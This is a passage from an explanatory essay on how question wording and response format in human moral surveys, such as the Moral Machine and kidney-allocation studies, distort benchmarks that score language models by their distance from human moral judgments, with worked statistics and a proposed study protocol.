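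error variance ≈ (framing variance / number of frames) + (person variance / number of people)

Framing variance measures how much the average answer differs between frames, and person variance measures how much people differ within a frame. Recruiting more people reduces only the error from person variance. A reference with one wording and one format has only one frame, so its framing variance is divided by 1 and doesn't shrink even if millions of people respond.

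In the disease problem, the shares choosing the sure option were 72 and 22 per cent, so each frame is 25 points from the two-frame average of 47 per cent. With 1,000 people, the sampling error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. A survey of 1,000 people that used only one of these frames would have a typical error of

√(25² + 1.6²) ≈ 25.05 points

With a million people, the error would still be 25.00 points. If the researchers instead spread the original 1,000 people over four frames that varied as much as these two, the error would fall to about 12.6 points.

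Most framing effects are smaller than this one, but as the sample grows, even a smaller effect soon causes more error than sampling does. The table gives the number of people at which the two errors are equal.

| Framing effect | Gap between two frames | Distance of each frame from their average | People needed for an equally small sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem | 50 points | 25 points | 4 |
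| Average in the metastudy of similar problems | 26 points | 13 points | 15 |
| Moral framing, corrected for unpublished studies | 10 points | 5 points | 100 |
| Question polarity | 4.6 points | 2.3 points | 470 |

The formula is approximate because nobody has a list of all reasonable frames to sample from, and two frames give only a crude estimate of how much a larger set would vary. The formula also leaves out differences in how people respond to the same frame, although that error shrinks as more people answer.

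The Moral Machine is an extreme case of a precise estimate whose standard error doesn't account for wording. Awad and colleagues estimated the age weight at 0.49 with a standard error of 0.0008, and left the confidence intervals off their chart because they were too narrow to matter. But the estimate comes from one question put to one website's visitors, and a change of only 0.05 from rewording it would be about 60 standard errors.

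### When two models can change places

A shift of d in the human weights changes any model's distance from them, and so its score, by at most d, by the triangle inequality. Lower scores are better, so at worst the shift adds d to the leading model's score and subtracts d from its rival's. This means it cannot reverse a lead of more than 2d.

The table shows what happens to three models if only the human age weight moves, from 0.49 to 0.39, so that d is 0.10.

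| Model | Its age weight | Distance from 0.49 | Distance from 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Model A starts 0.14 ahead of B but ends up behind it. It stays ahead of C, which it initially led by 0.24, more than twice the shift.

With nine weights, the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. The exact relation is

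D′² = D² + d² − 2 × Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)(h′ᵢ − hᵢ)

where D and D′ are the model's scores before and after the shift, mᵢ is the model's weight, hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the old and new human weights, and the sum runs over all nine. Take a model with a score of 0.90 and a shift of 0.20. If the human weights move straight towards the model, its score falls to 0.70, and if they move directly away, it rises to 1.10. If they move only on weights where the model already matched people, the score rises to just √(0.81 + 0.04) ≈ 0.92. For a shift in a random direction, the typical change is about a third of d.

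Framing can shift people's answers in a consistent direction, and the models' errors are also systematic. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found that many models had the same preferences as people, but stronger. GPT-4's weights for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. A frame that made people more decisive on these two factors would move the human reference closer to many models at once, improving their scores without changing their ranking much. The ranking is most likely to change when the models' errors are in opposite directions.

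### An AI that ignores gender

The response format can produce much larger changes. When Bigman and Gray forced people to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women and 12.3 per cent saved men, a net share of 0.754 in favour of women. An AI that ignores gender has a net share of 0, so it differs from this reference by about 0.75.

When equal treatment was offered as a third option, only 2.1 per cent of people favoured either women or men, so the net share must lie between −0.021 and 0.021. The same AI is now at most 0.02 from the human answers. Adding the third option moves an AI that always saves women further from them.

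| AI | Distance from the forced choices | Distance when people could choose equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender | 0.75 | At most 0.02 |
| Always saves women | 0.25 | At least 0.98 |

With forced choices, the AI that always saves women looks three times as close to people as the one that ignores gender.

These net shares differ from AMCEs because Bigman and Gray asked about men and women without describing them further, while an AMCE averages over cases in which other features also vary. The Moral Machine's AMCE for gender is only about 0.1, so an AI that ignores gender loses little there. Scoring equal treatment as zero also oversimplifies, because people who want different impartial rules get the same score.

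### One set of human weights for 75 models

Whether framing affects published rankings depends on how far apart the models' scores are. In Takemoto's 2026 comparison of 75 model configurations with the Moral Machine's weights, the distance from those weights fell by about 21 per cent for each tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

One of the fitted lines puts a model with one billion parameters at 1.39, one with 100 billion at about 0.89 and one with a trillion at about 0.71. A shift of more than 0.09 in the human weights could therefore be enough to reverse the order of the two larger models. Reversing the order of the smallest and largest would take a shift of at least 0.34.

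The next table compares these figures with some shifts that a different frame might cause. The human weights are rounded.

| Change in the human weights | Size of the shift | Largest lead it could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 0.09, as with question polarity | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The age weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27, as with a rewording of d = 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| The weights for status, fitness and gender fall to 0 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
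| The weights for age, status, fitness and gender fall to 0 | 0.62 | 1.23 |

The shift of 0.37 is based on the Moral Machine's sliders, where Awad and colleagues found that equal treatment was the most common position for these three factors. But the most common answer is not the average, so the true shift would probably be smaller. The shift of 0.62 assumes that everybody wants cars to ignore personal features entirely, which goes beyond what the surveys found for age.

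The 52 models in the *Large-scale* study had distances from about 0.6 to 2.0, so no change in the table, even the shift of 0.62, could put the worst model above the best. But the typical proprietary model had a distance of 0.9 and the typical open-source model 1.2, and a single rewording of the age question could in principle reverse that gap. The GPT-4 versions ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models from 0.7 to 0.8, close enough that changing one weight by the amount found for question polarity could reorder them.

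GPT-3.5 shows how a single weight can change which model is closer to humans. Its latest versions in that study had an age weight near 0, which counted as a persistent deviation from the human weight of about 0.5. This difference adds 0.49² ≈ 0.24 to the squared distance. If the human weight were 0, a version at a distance of 0.85 would move to √(0.85² − 0.24) ≈ 0.69. A rival at 0.60 that had matched the human age weight exactly would move to √(0.60² + 0.24) ≈ 0.77, making it the more distant of the two.

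A less extreme human reference would narrow the gap between GPT-3.5 and its rival but not reverse their order. In Bigman and Gray's survey, about 77 per cent of people chose equal treatment on age, so the net share favouring the young was at most 0.23. If 0.23 replaced the human age weight, GPT-3.5 would score about 0.73 and its rival about 0.65, reducing the rival's lead from 0.25 to 0.08.

Who answers the questions seems to matter less. Awad and colleagues examined how respondents' age, education, gender, income, politics and religion related to the nine weights, and every effect was below 0.1. A researcher who considers only the sample's demographics could therefore miss a larger source of error in the question itself.

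Takemoto's overall trend is probably less sensitive to the choice of human reference than the order of any two models. A new reference would remove the trend only if it changed the scores of larger and smaller models in systematically different ways, which could happen if models of similar size make similar errors. Takemoto has published every model's weights, so anyone could recalculate the trend against a different human reference.

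### How much agreement is possible

Some studies count how often an AI gives the same answer as a person. Even an AI that knew each person's usual answer would score below 100 per cent, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. In one of the contested kidney cases that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, people gave their usual answer about 86 per cent of the time, so an AI that always gave each person's usual answer would match about 86 per cent of the recorded answers.

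A repeated answer from the same person would do worse. Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, which happens with probability

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

This assumes that everyone is equally stable. In fact, response stability had a standard deviation of about 14 points between people, and allowing for that spread gives

0.76 + 2 × 0.14² ≈ 0.80

To see why the spread helps, imagine that half of the people never change their answer and the other half give their usual answer 72 per cent of the time. The average stability is still 86 per cent. When asked twice, the first group always give the same answer and the second group do so about 60 per cent of the time, for an average of 80 per cent.

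An AI that matched 82 per cent of people's original answers in such a case would do slightly better than the same people would if asked again. A reader who took 100 per cent as the human standard would think the AI was 18 points short.

The limit depends on the mix of cases. Boerstler and colleagues repeated six cases in their second study, three of them easy, and the average stability was 93 per cent. Researchers can therefore raise the limit just by including more easy cases. The limit also depends on what the AI knows about the person. In the contested case above, 63 per cent of choices favoured the first patient, so an AI that gave everybody the same answer could match at most 63 per cent of them.

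A mismatch between frames lowers the limit further. Suppose an AI has learned everyone's usual answers under one frame, but the recorded answers come from another frame in which 22 per cent of people usually answer differently. The AI would match

0.78 × 0.86 + 0.22 × 0.14 ≈ 0.70

or 70 per cent. The 22 per cent comes from the average gap between frames in published experiments on moral questions, so the result is only an illustration.

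These limits apply to predicting individual answers. If people's changes of mind cancel out, the share choosing the first patient can stay at 63 per cent, and an AI can match it exactly by choosing that patient 63 per cent of the time. A distance score based on population averages can therefore reach zero even when individuals change their answers.

### Contested kidney cases

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's decisions about kidney patients with those of language models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model answered the same 14 cases 60 times. Across the cases, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent for the models.

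Repeated answers from one model are not the same as single answers from many people. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital or company would typically put many queries to one system. The difference is also large enough that a modest framing effect would be unlikely to remove it.

How well an AI does depends on what the score measures. An AI that always gave the majority's answer would match 82.7 per cent of the human answers, the most any AI could match by giving one fixed answer to each case. But it would score poorly on reproducing the spread of human opinion, because its answers would show no disagreement.

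Dickerson and colleagues also gave the models cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study. The models' choices matched people's in the easy cases, but in the contested ones the models often picked the patient fewer people chose. The models seemed to give more weight to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity.

Framing is a greater concern here because some of the majorities were narrow. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the more popular patient got 53, 63 and 72 per cent of the choices in the three contested cases. A net shift of about 3 points would reverse the smallest majority, and question polarity produced a larger shift, 4.6 points, in everyday dilemmas. Reversing the other two majorities would take shifts of about 13 and 22 points. The study had only 52 participants, so sampling error alone makes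 it uncertain which patient the wider population would favour in the closest case.

When the public is almost evenly divided, a model that always picks the same patient is about 50 points from the public's split, whichever patient it picks. A small framing effect hardly changes that distance. Reporting the distance would be more informative than marking the model wrong for picking the patient with 47 per cent support.

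Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on the decisions of 132 people, who had each judged 40 cases. They used 30 of each person's cases for training and 10 for testing. The best model's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent. A decision tree, a much simpler program that applies a series of yes-or-no rules, reached 77.6 per cent.

The models saw the patients' details but nothing that identified who was deciding, so disagreement between people limited the models' accuracy, as did any inconsistency in each person's answers. The limit must be below 100 per cent, but its exact value is unknown because it depends on how much these people disagreed about these cases and how consistently each of them answered. Such different methods gave similar results, which suggests that the limit may not be far above 77 per cent.

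### Matching people under one frame only

Matching people under one frame does not guarantee a match under another. The disease problem gives a simple example with three imaginary AIs.

| AI | Chooses the sure option (gain / loss frame) | Distance from people, gain frame | Distance from people, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the frame, matches people on gains | 72% / 72% | 0 points | 50 points |
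| Ignores the frame, matches the human average | 47% / 47% | 25 points | 25 points |
| Changes its answers as people do | 72% / 22% | 0 points | 0 points |

A test that used only the gain frame would give two of these AIs a perfect score, although one of them differs from people in the loss frame by the full size of the original framing effect. It would also penalise the AI that matches the average human answer across both frames. A test with one frame cannot detect whether an AI copies people's framing effects, which is a separate question from whether it should.

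Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested something close to this on 22 models. Their dilemmas set a moral rule, such as not killing, against a reason to break it. They then changed the description in one of three ways: spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the person deciding.

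Only some of these changes are framing effects in the strict sense. Saving your family is a different outcome from saving strangers, so a person can answer the two versions differently without being inconsistent. Spelling out an implied benefit is closer to rewording. All three still test whether a model's answers change when people's do.

Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person one version of every dilemma. People chose to break the rule more often in all three variations, by 12.2 percentage points when breaking it helped somebody close to them, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the benefit was explicit. Most models also moved towards breaking the rule, but on average they responded most to explicit benefits.

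A model that matched people better on the original dilemmas did not always match their shifts better. GPT-4o mini fell into the same broad category as people (for, against or divided) on 13 of the 20 original dilemmas. OpenHermes, an older and smaller model, did so on only 7. Yet OpenHermes's shifts had a higher rank correlation with the human shifts, both when the benefit was explicit (0.52 against 0.40) and when the suffering was vivid (0.61 against 0.50).

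The survey is too small to support much of a conclusion about individual models. If the 132 people were spread evenly over four versions, about 33 saw each one. The standard error of the shift in a single dilemma would then be about 12 points, as large as the average shift. This noise weakens the correlations. With only 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and many of the reported ones do not. The human shifts averaged over all 20 dilemmas are more reliable, but the differences between the three averages are small enough to be due to chance.

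### Varying the prompt but not the questionnaire

Language models are sensitive to wording, so many researchers now vary their prompts. Sauter and Schirmer asked each model every question in three forms and two orders, ten times each, and combined the 60 answers. Dickerson and colleagues shuffled their 14 kidney cases, swapped the order of the two patients, and removed the model's memory of earlier cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the same patients every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in 5 of the 14 cases when the patients' order was swapped, and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preference in 6 when the cases were shuffled.

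The human participants all answered the 14 cases in the original order, so these data cannot show whether shuffling the cases would have changed their answers too, as it did in the trolley experiments.

A short addition to the prompt can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) compared models told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a conservative or somebody with a PhD, with the matching group of Moral Machine visitors. Without such instructions, GPT-4o's distance from the human answers was 0.85 and GPT-3.5's was 1.02. With them, GPT-4o's distance ranged from 0.71 to 1.16, and GPT-3.5 was closer to the human answers than GPT-4o in 7 of the 14 comparisons. The human reference changed too, but the groups of people differed much less from one another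 than the models' answers did, so the prompts probably caused most of the change in distance.

Averaging a model's answers over several prompts is a sensible way to reduce this variation, but the average can hide it. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose the worse of two violations of moral values such as loyalty and care. They compared 30 sets of answers in which only the order of the two options differed. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of the values or whether it had a consistent ranking.

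When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have nearly the same consistent ranking, which agreed with most people's about which violation was worst and which was least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking under any single set of conditions, so anyone comparing only the averages would have seen a human-like ranking that these models never showed.

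Averaging across frames for only the AI or only the human reference can also make the AI seem to differ from people when it does not. Suppose a researcher tests the imaginary AI that changes its answers to the disease problem as people do. Asked in both frames, it averages 47 per cent. If the human reference contains only the gain frame, the AI appears to be 25 points from people. Testing it in the gain frame alone would have correctly shown no difference for that frame.

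In the variance formula, using more prompts reduces the framing variance in the model's answers, but the number of human frames is still 1. If people and models respond to frames in similar ways, asking both in the same frame cancels some of the framing effect. Varying only the model's prompt loses that advantage.

Takemoto used the same prompt for every model, so differences between prompts could not explain differences between models, but the prompt was not the question that people answered. The forced choice also affects models differently. In the original 2023 study, Takemoto told models to pick one of two cases and dropped any response that did not clearly do so. This removed about 5 per cent of responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and about 20 per cent from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter version almost never picked a case, so Takemoto left it out. A model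 that refused to choose because it treated both groups equally would get no credit, even if most people would have given the same answer had the website offered it.

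## Building a reference that allows for framing

Offering people an equal-treatment option would give credit to a model that treats both groups equally, but the reference would still come from a single frame. A reference that allows for framing needs human answers from several frames and a rule for turning them into a score.

### Averaging over frames

The simplest rule is to average the answers across frames. In the disease problem, an average of 47 per cent choose the sure option. The error from framing shrinks as researchers add frames.

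Whoever builds the reference has to decide which frames to include and how much weight to give each one. A reference built from five versions of the gain wording and one of the loss wording would put the average at about 64 per cent. One defensible choice is to weight each frame by how often it will appear when the AI is used, though these frequencies are often unknown. Under this approach, a medical assistant that mostly reads survival rates would get a reference based mainly on gain frames. Equal weights are easier to defend, but they still depend on whether two similar wordings count as one frame or two.

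The average may also not match anyone's view. In Bigman and Gray's survey, the net share favouring women was about 0.75 when people had to choose and almost 0 when they could choose equal treatment. The average is about 0.38, which an AI would match by saving women in 69 per cent of cases. People did not do this in either format.

Averaging also pulls results towards an even split. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of a referendum with two versions of the question, each shown to half the voters. People who follow the wording vote yes on one version and no on the other, so as a group they always split evenly. Suppose 60 per cent of voters ignore the wording, and three quarters of those are in favour. The result is

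0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 50 = 65 per cent

A proposal that needed a two-thirds majority would fail, although 75 per cent of the voters with a steady view supported it.

### Giving people and the AI the same frames

Researchers can avoid averaging by giving people and the AI the same wording, order and format, then comparing them frame by frame. Two numbers summarise the comparison. If h₁ and h₂ are the shares of people choosing an option under two frames, and m₁ and m₂ are the AI's shares, then

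level gap = (m₁ + m₂)/2 − (h₁ + h₂)/2

shift gap = (m₁ − m₂) − (h₁ − h₂)

An AI that gives the human average in both versions of the disease problem has a level gap of 0 and a shift gap of −50 points, while one whose answers change as people's do has a gap of 0 on both measures.

A model can match people's responses to familiar text without responding to the same features of it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models reproduced human moral ratings of 30 scenarios but diverged from people after small edits to the scenarios. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. This isn't a framing effect, because the edit changes the facts. Still, testing only the original scenarios would have missed the difference.

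The people in the reference should also get the same instructions as the model. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley dilemmas under ten prompts, including one based on utilitarianism and one on loyalty to family. The utilitarian prompt led models to intervene most often, in 82 per cent of cases, and put them furthest from the human consensus. A fair comparison for that prompt would be with people who had also been told to think as utilitarians.

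The main objection to matching is that it can reward an AI for copying human errors. If wording distorts people's settled values, a shift gap of 0 means that the AI has the same distortion. But if the two versions convey different information, an AI that ignores the difference is missing that information. Researchers should therefore keep the shift gap separate from the main score unless they can say which explanation applies. Developers may have some control over the gap. Sauter and Schirmer were able to make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activations, and they suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more.

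Matching also requires more data, because researchers must collect human answers for every new frame. Shifts between frames are harder to measure precisely than levels. With 1,000 people per frame, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for one share near 50 per cent and 2.2 points for the difference between two such shares.

### Relying on consistent choosers

Goldin and Reck developed a way to estimate what consistent choosers prefer, even when each person has seen only one frame. In the disease problem, 22 per cent of students chose the sure option despite the loss frame, and 28 per cent chose the gamble despite the gain frame. If nobody moves against the frame, these people would have chosen the same way under either wording, so

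share who are consistent = 0.22 + 0.28 = 0.50

share of these who prefer the sure option = 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The frame does not change which option a person really prefers.
- The frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose, which random assignment ensures.
- People who choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
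- Nobody moves against the frame.

The first assumption fails if readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, because the two versions then describe different outcomes. The third fails if some bias affects both frames. For example, people forced to choose between men and women might favor women whether the question mentions saving or killing. The method would then record a preference for women, although nearly everyone chose equal treatment when it was an option. The method can correct only for the frames that researchers tested.

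The fourth assumption is probably false in the disease problem, which would pull the estimate towards 50 per cent, because people who move against the frame look like consistent choosers split equally between the two options. If 10 per cent of the students moved against the frame, only 30 per cent would be truly consistent, and 12 / 30 = 40 per cent of those would prefer the sure option. Without the fourth assumption, 44 per cent is therefore an upper limit. Ordinary inconsistency has a similar effect. If every student chose partly at random, as in the earlier calculation, 38 per cent would answer consistently by chance, and 42 per cent of those would have picked the sure option.

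It is harder to tell what the other half of the students prefer, because they switch with the frame. If none of them prefers the sure option, 22 per cent of the whole population does, and if all of them do, 72 per cent does. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 0 and 94 per cent. Preferences would then be uncertain even if there were no framing effect, since if 60 per cent of people choose an option under each frame, as few as 20 per cent might prefer it.

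Goldin and Reck show how further assumptions narrow the range, using data from an American company's pension plan. When the company began enrolling new employees unless they opted out, participation rose from 49 per cent to 86 per cent. If the default never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice, 63 per cent of employees would have made the same choice under either system, and 78 per cent of those preferred to enrol.

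| Assumption about the employees who switch | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None, and some people may move against the default | 35 to 100% |
| None, but nobody moves against the default | 49 to 86% |
| They are no keener to enrol than consistent employees | 49 to 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75% |
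| They follow the default because they care less about the choice | 69% |

Better-paid employees were more consistent and keener to enrol, so those who switched probably differed from those who didn't. A similar adjustment would be harder for moral trade-offs, because measures of thinking style have not reliably predicted whose answers change with the framing.

Goldin and Reck also suggest varying something that makes people more or less susceptible to the frame without changing what they want, such as time pressure. In an invented example, reducing time pressure raises the share of people who choose the same option under both frames from 75 to 95 per cent of everyone, and the share who choose option A under both frames from 40 to 45 per cent. Among the people who became consistent, 5 / 20 = 25 per cent prefer A, compared with 40 / 75 = 53 per cent of those who were consistent all along.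 For dilemmas about lives, it is hard to be sure that hurrying people leaves their values unchanged.

A reference that leaves out half the public is a weak basis for saying that an AI agrees with the public. Some researchers may still treat the 44 per cent as the final answer, because they doubt that the switchers have any preference to find.

### Keeping only the preferences that no frame reverses

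Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, under any frame. If the choice depends on the frame, the two options stay unranked. This rule does not require a guess about what people really want.

The person in the earlier example values one child's life at between two and three adults' lives. If frames can move this rate anywhere within that range, researchers only need to check the two ends. Saving *c* children is better than saving *a* adults at every rate in the range if 2*c* is greater than *a*, and worse at every rate if *a* is greater than 3*c*. An AI that saved 15 adults instead of 10 children would contradict this person, but if the choice were between 25 adults and 10 children, it could save either group without contradicting them.

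Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never run in a circle, so a series of apparent improvements cannot lead back to where it started. The proof requires the person's choices from larger sets of options as well as from pairs. Offered only pairs, somebody might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the same person chooses A when all three are available, C no longer counts as better than A, which breaks the circle. Most of the tests described so far offered people only pairs.

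The rule gets less informative as researchers add frames, since a new frame can remove a ranking but never create one. With enough frames there may be no rankings left, and a single careless click can remove one that reflects a firm preference. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow researchers to discard a frame if there is evidence that people misunderstood their options. A failed comprehension test would count, as would a person's statement that they had overlooked something. This gives researchers some freedom to drop inconvenient frames, so they should show the results with and without any disputed ones.

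Because the rule applies to individuals, a reference based on it needs data from people who have each answered under every frame. For each pair of options, their answers divide them into three groups. For example, 60 per cent might always save the children, 10 per cent might always save the adults, and 30 per cent might change their choice depending on the frame. An AI that saves the children would then contradict 10 per cent of people, and one that saves the adults would contradict 60 per cent.

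### Scoring an AI against a range

Researchers with only group data can use a range for each weight. If the human weight lies between L and U across the frames tested, and the AI's weight is m, the distance is

- L − m if m is below L
- 0 if m is between L and U
- m − U if m is above U

For example, a rewording with an effect of d = 0.3 would move the human weight for age between about 0.27 and 0.50. An AI with a weight of 0.54 would be 0.04 above that range, one with 0.30 would be inside it, and one with 0.20 would be 0.07 below it.

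A wide range makes a good score easy to get. If the net share favouring women can be anything from 0 to 0.75, an AI that ignores gender and one that saves women seven times out of eight both get a perfect score. The width of the range should therefore appear next to the score.

A frame that raises one of the nine weights may lower another, so an AI at the top of all nine ranges would score 0 even if people never answered that way under any frame. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the whole distance score separately for each frame. They can then call one model closer to people than another only if it is closer under every frame. In the earlier example, models A and B were both closer than C at human age weights of 0.49 and 0.39, but the order of A and B changed between the two. This rule would rank both ahead of C but would not rank A against B.

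### Asking people to reconcile their answers

Another approach is to show people their conflicting answers and ask what they now think. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) tested this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices presented the same gamble in two forms, such as a two-stage version and its one-stage equivalent. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could keep both answers, change one or swap both. The researchers also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, to see whether the question alone made people change their minds.

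The main results come from 237 students who returned for a second round two to four weeks later. They made their answers consistent in 46 per cent of the conflicts, but changed only 1.9 per cent of the pairs that already agreed. Over the two rounds, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent.

This is good evidence that people did not want to keep many of the original differences. Of the reasons students gave for revising an answer, 46 per cent were that they had made a mistake, and 38 per cent were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. When they kept different answers, the most common reason they gave was that the situations really were different (57 per cent), followed by indifference (25 per cent).

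This greater consistency is weaker evidence that people had discovered a settled preference. When Benjamin and colleagues compared each student's choices in the two rounds, 68 per cent matched before any reconsideration and 72 per cent matched afterwards. Students became much more consistent within a session but only slightly more consistent between sessions, so some may just have been making their answers agree. Asking students whether two answers should match may itself suggest that they should, although very few said they had answered to please the researchers.

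Other attempts to make people think harder have had mixed results. Benjamin and colleagues cite one experiment in which writing down reasons eliminated the difference between the "lives saved" and "lives lost" wordings, and three in which it only reduced framing effects. But *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) found that asking people to justify their choices did not reduce framing effects. Brief reflection also did not help the philosophers who judged trolley cases.

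People may also endorse a principle without following it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, participants chose to adopt rules of consistent choice for gambles with small stakes about 85 per cent of the time. When one of their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they changed the choice in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left both unchanged in 37 per cent.

Even if a revised answer is stable, there must be a reason to give it more weight than the original ones. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the revised answer is closer to what a person would choose after full deliberation and without mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel object to giving such answers automatic priority, because choosing between two earlier choices is itself another choice, made under another frame. If it conflicts with the others, a further choice would be needed to decide between them, and so on without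 end.

The case for using the revised answer is strongest when someone can identify a mistake in the original answer, such as a misread number. It is weaker when the questions changed what the person wants, because different questions might have changed it in another direction. A reference should therefore include both the original and revised answers, along with a record of who revised them, since people willing to sit through a long second session may not resemble the rest of the public.

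### A protocol for one trade-off

Suppose researchers want to compare how people and an AI weigh children's lives against adults'. In their scenario, a rescue boat can reach only one of two groups before they drown. One group has 10 children, and the other has 10, 15, 20, 25 or 35 adults. The introduction gives every participant all the facts, including what happens to the group left behind.

The researchers use four frames, combining two wordings with two response formats. The options describe either who will be saved or who will die. Half of the participants must choose a group, and the others can also toss a coin, which gives both groups the same chance. The coin toss is a specific rule, so it avoids the vagueness of "treat equally".

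A sample of 4,000 people, recruited to resemble the population of interest, gives 1,000 per frame. A 10-point difference between two wordings would be about 4.5 times its standard error, so the study would rarely miss it. A 4.6-point difference, like the one for question polarity, would be only about twice its standard error, so the study would miss it roughly half the time.

Each person judges all five cases in random order, with the groups on random sides of the screen. Software could instead choose each new case based on a person's earlier answers, which often takes fewer questions. But Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that this method assumes stable preferences that do not depend on question order. In their simulations, it did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when preferences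 changed drastically and the cases had many features. Random order also gives about 200 answers per case in each frame from people who saw that case first, so no earlier case could have influenced those answers.

A week later, the researchers invite back the 2,000 people who had to choose a group. Half of those who return see exactly the same questions and layout, and the rest see the other wording. Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers to repeated kidney cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time, so some answers would change even with the same wording. If 14 per cent of answers change under the same wording and 26 per cent under the other, the other wording adds about 12 percentage points. If only a third return, each half would still have about 330 people.

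At the end of the second session, people who gave conflicting answers under the two wordings see both answers and can keep or change them. Some people whose answers agreed get the same choice, as in the Cornell experiment. The researchers keep these revised answers separate from the main reference.

The AI gets the same text in the same random sequences, with its earlier answers in view, since people can remember theirs. The table shows invented results for the choice between 10 children and 20 adults when there is no coin toss.

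| | Share saving the children, "saved" wording | Share saving the children, "die" wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 50% | 56% |
| AI 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| AI 2 | 60% | 48% | 54% |

AI 1 matches the human average and stays within the human range of 50 to 62 per cent. But AI 2 is closer under each wording, missing the human figure by 2 points where AI 1 misses by 6, and its answers shift by 12 points, as people's do. If nobody moved against the frame, 50 per cent of people would save the children under both wordings and 38 per cent under neither. That means 50 / (50 + 38) ≈ 57 per cent of consistent choosers would save the children, which is slightly closer to AI 1. The researchers therefore need to choose their scoring rule before they see the results. If they think the wording distorts people's values, they have a reason to prefer AI 1. If they want to predict what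 people will say under a particular wording, AI 2 is better.

For the frames with a coin toss, they compare all three shares. They count an AI's refusal to favour either group as a coin toss only if the AI accepts tossing a coin as the rule.

Published human comparisons often omit details that readers need to check for framing. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of how well AI systems understand images. Of these, 49 gave a human result, but only one stated a time limit and only one stated the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers report how many people took part, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the AI's. A report on the rescue study should add the full text of every frame, the results for each frame and for first answers alone, how often people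 changed their answers when the wording was identical, and the number of people who dropped out or chose the coin toss. If it also included the individual answers, other researchers could apply a different scoring rule without asking 4,000 people again.
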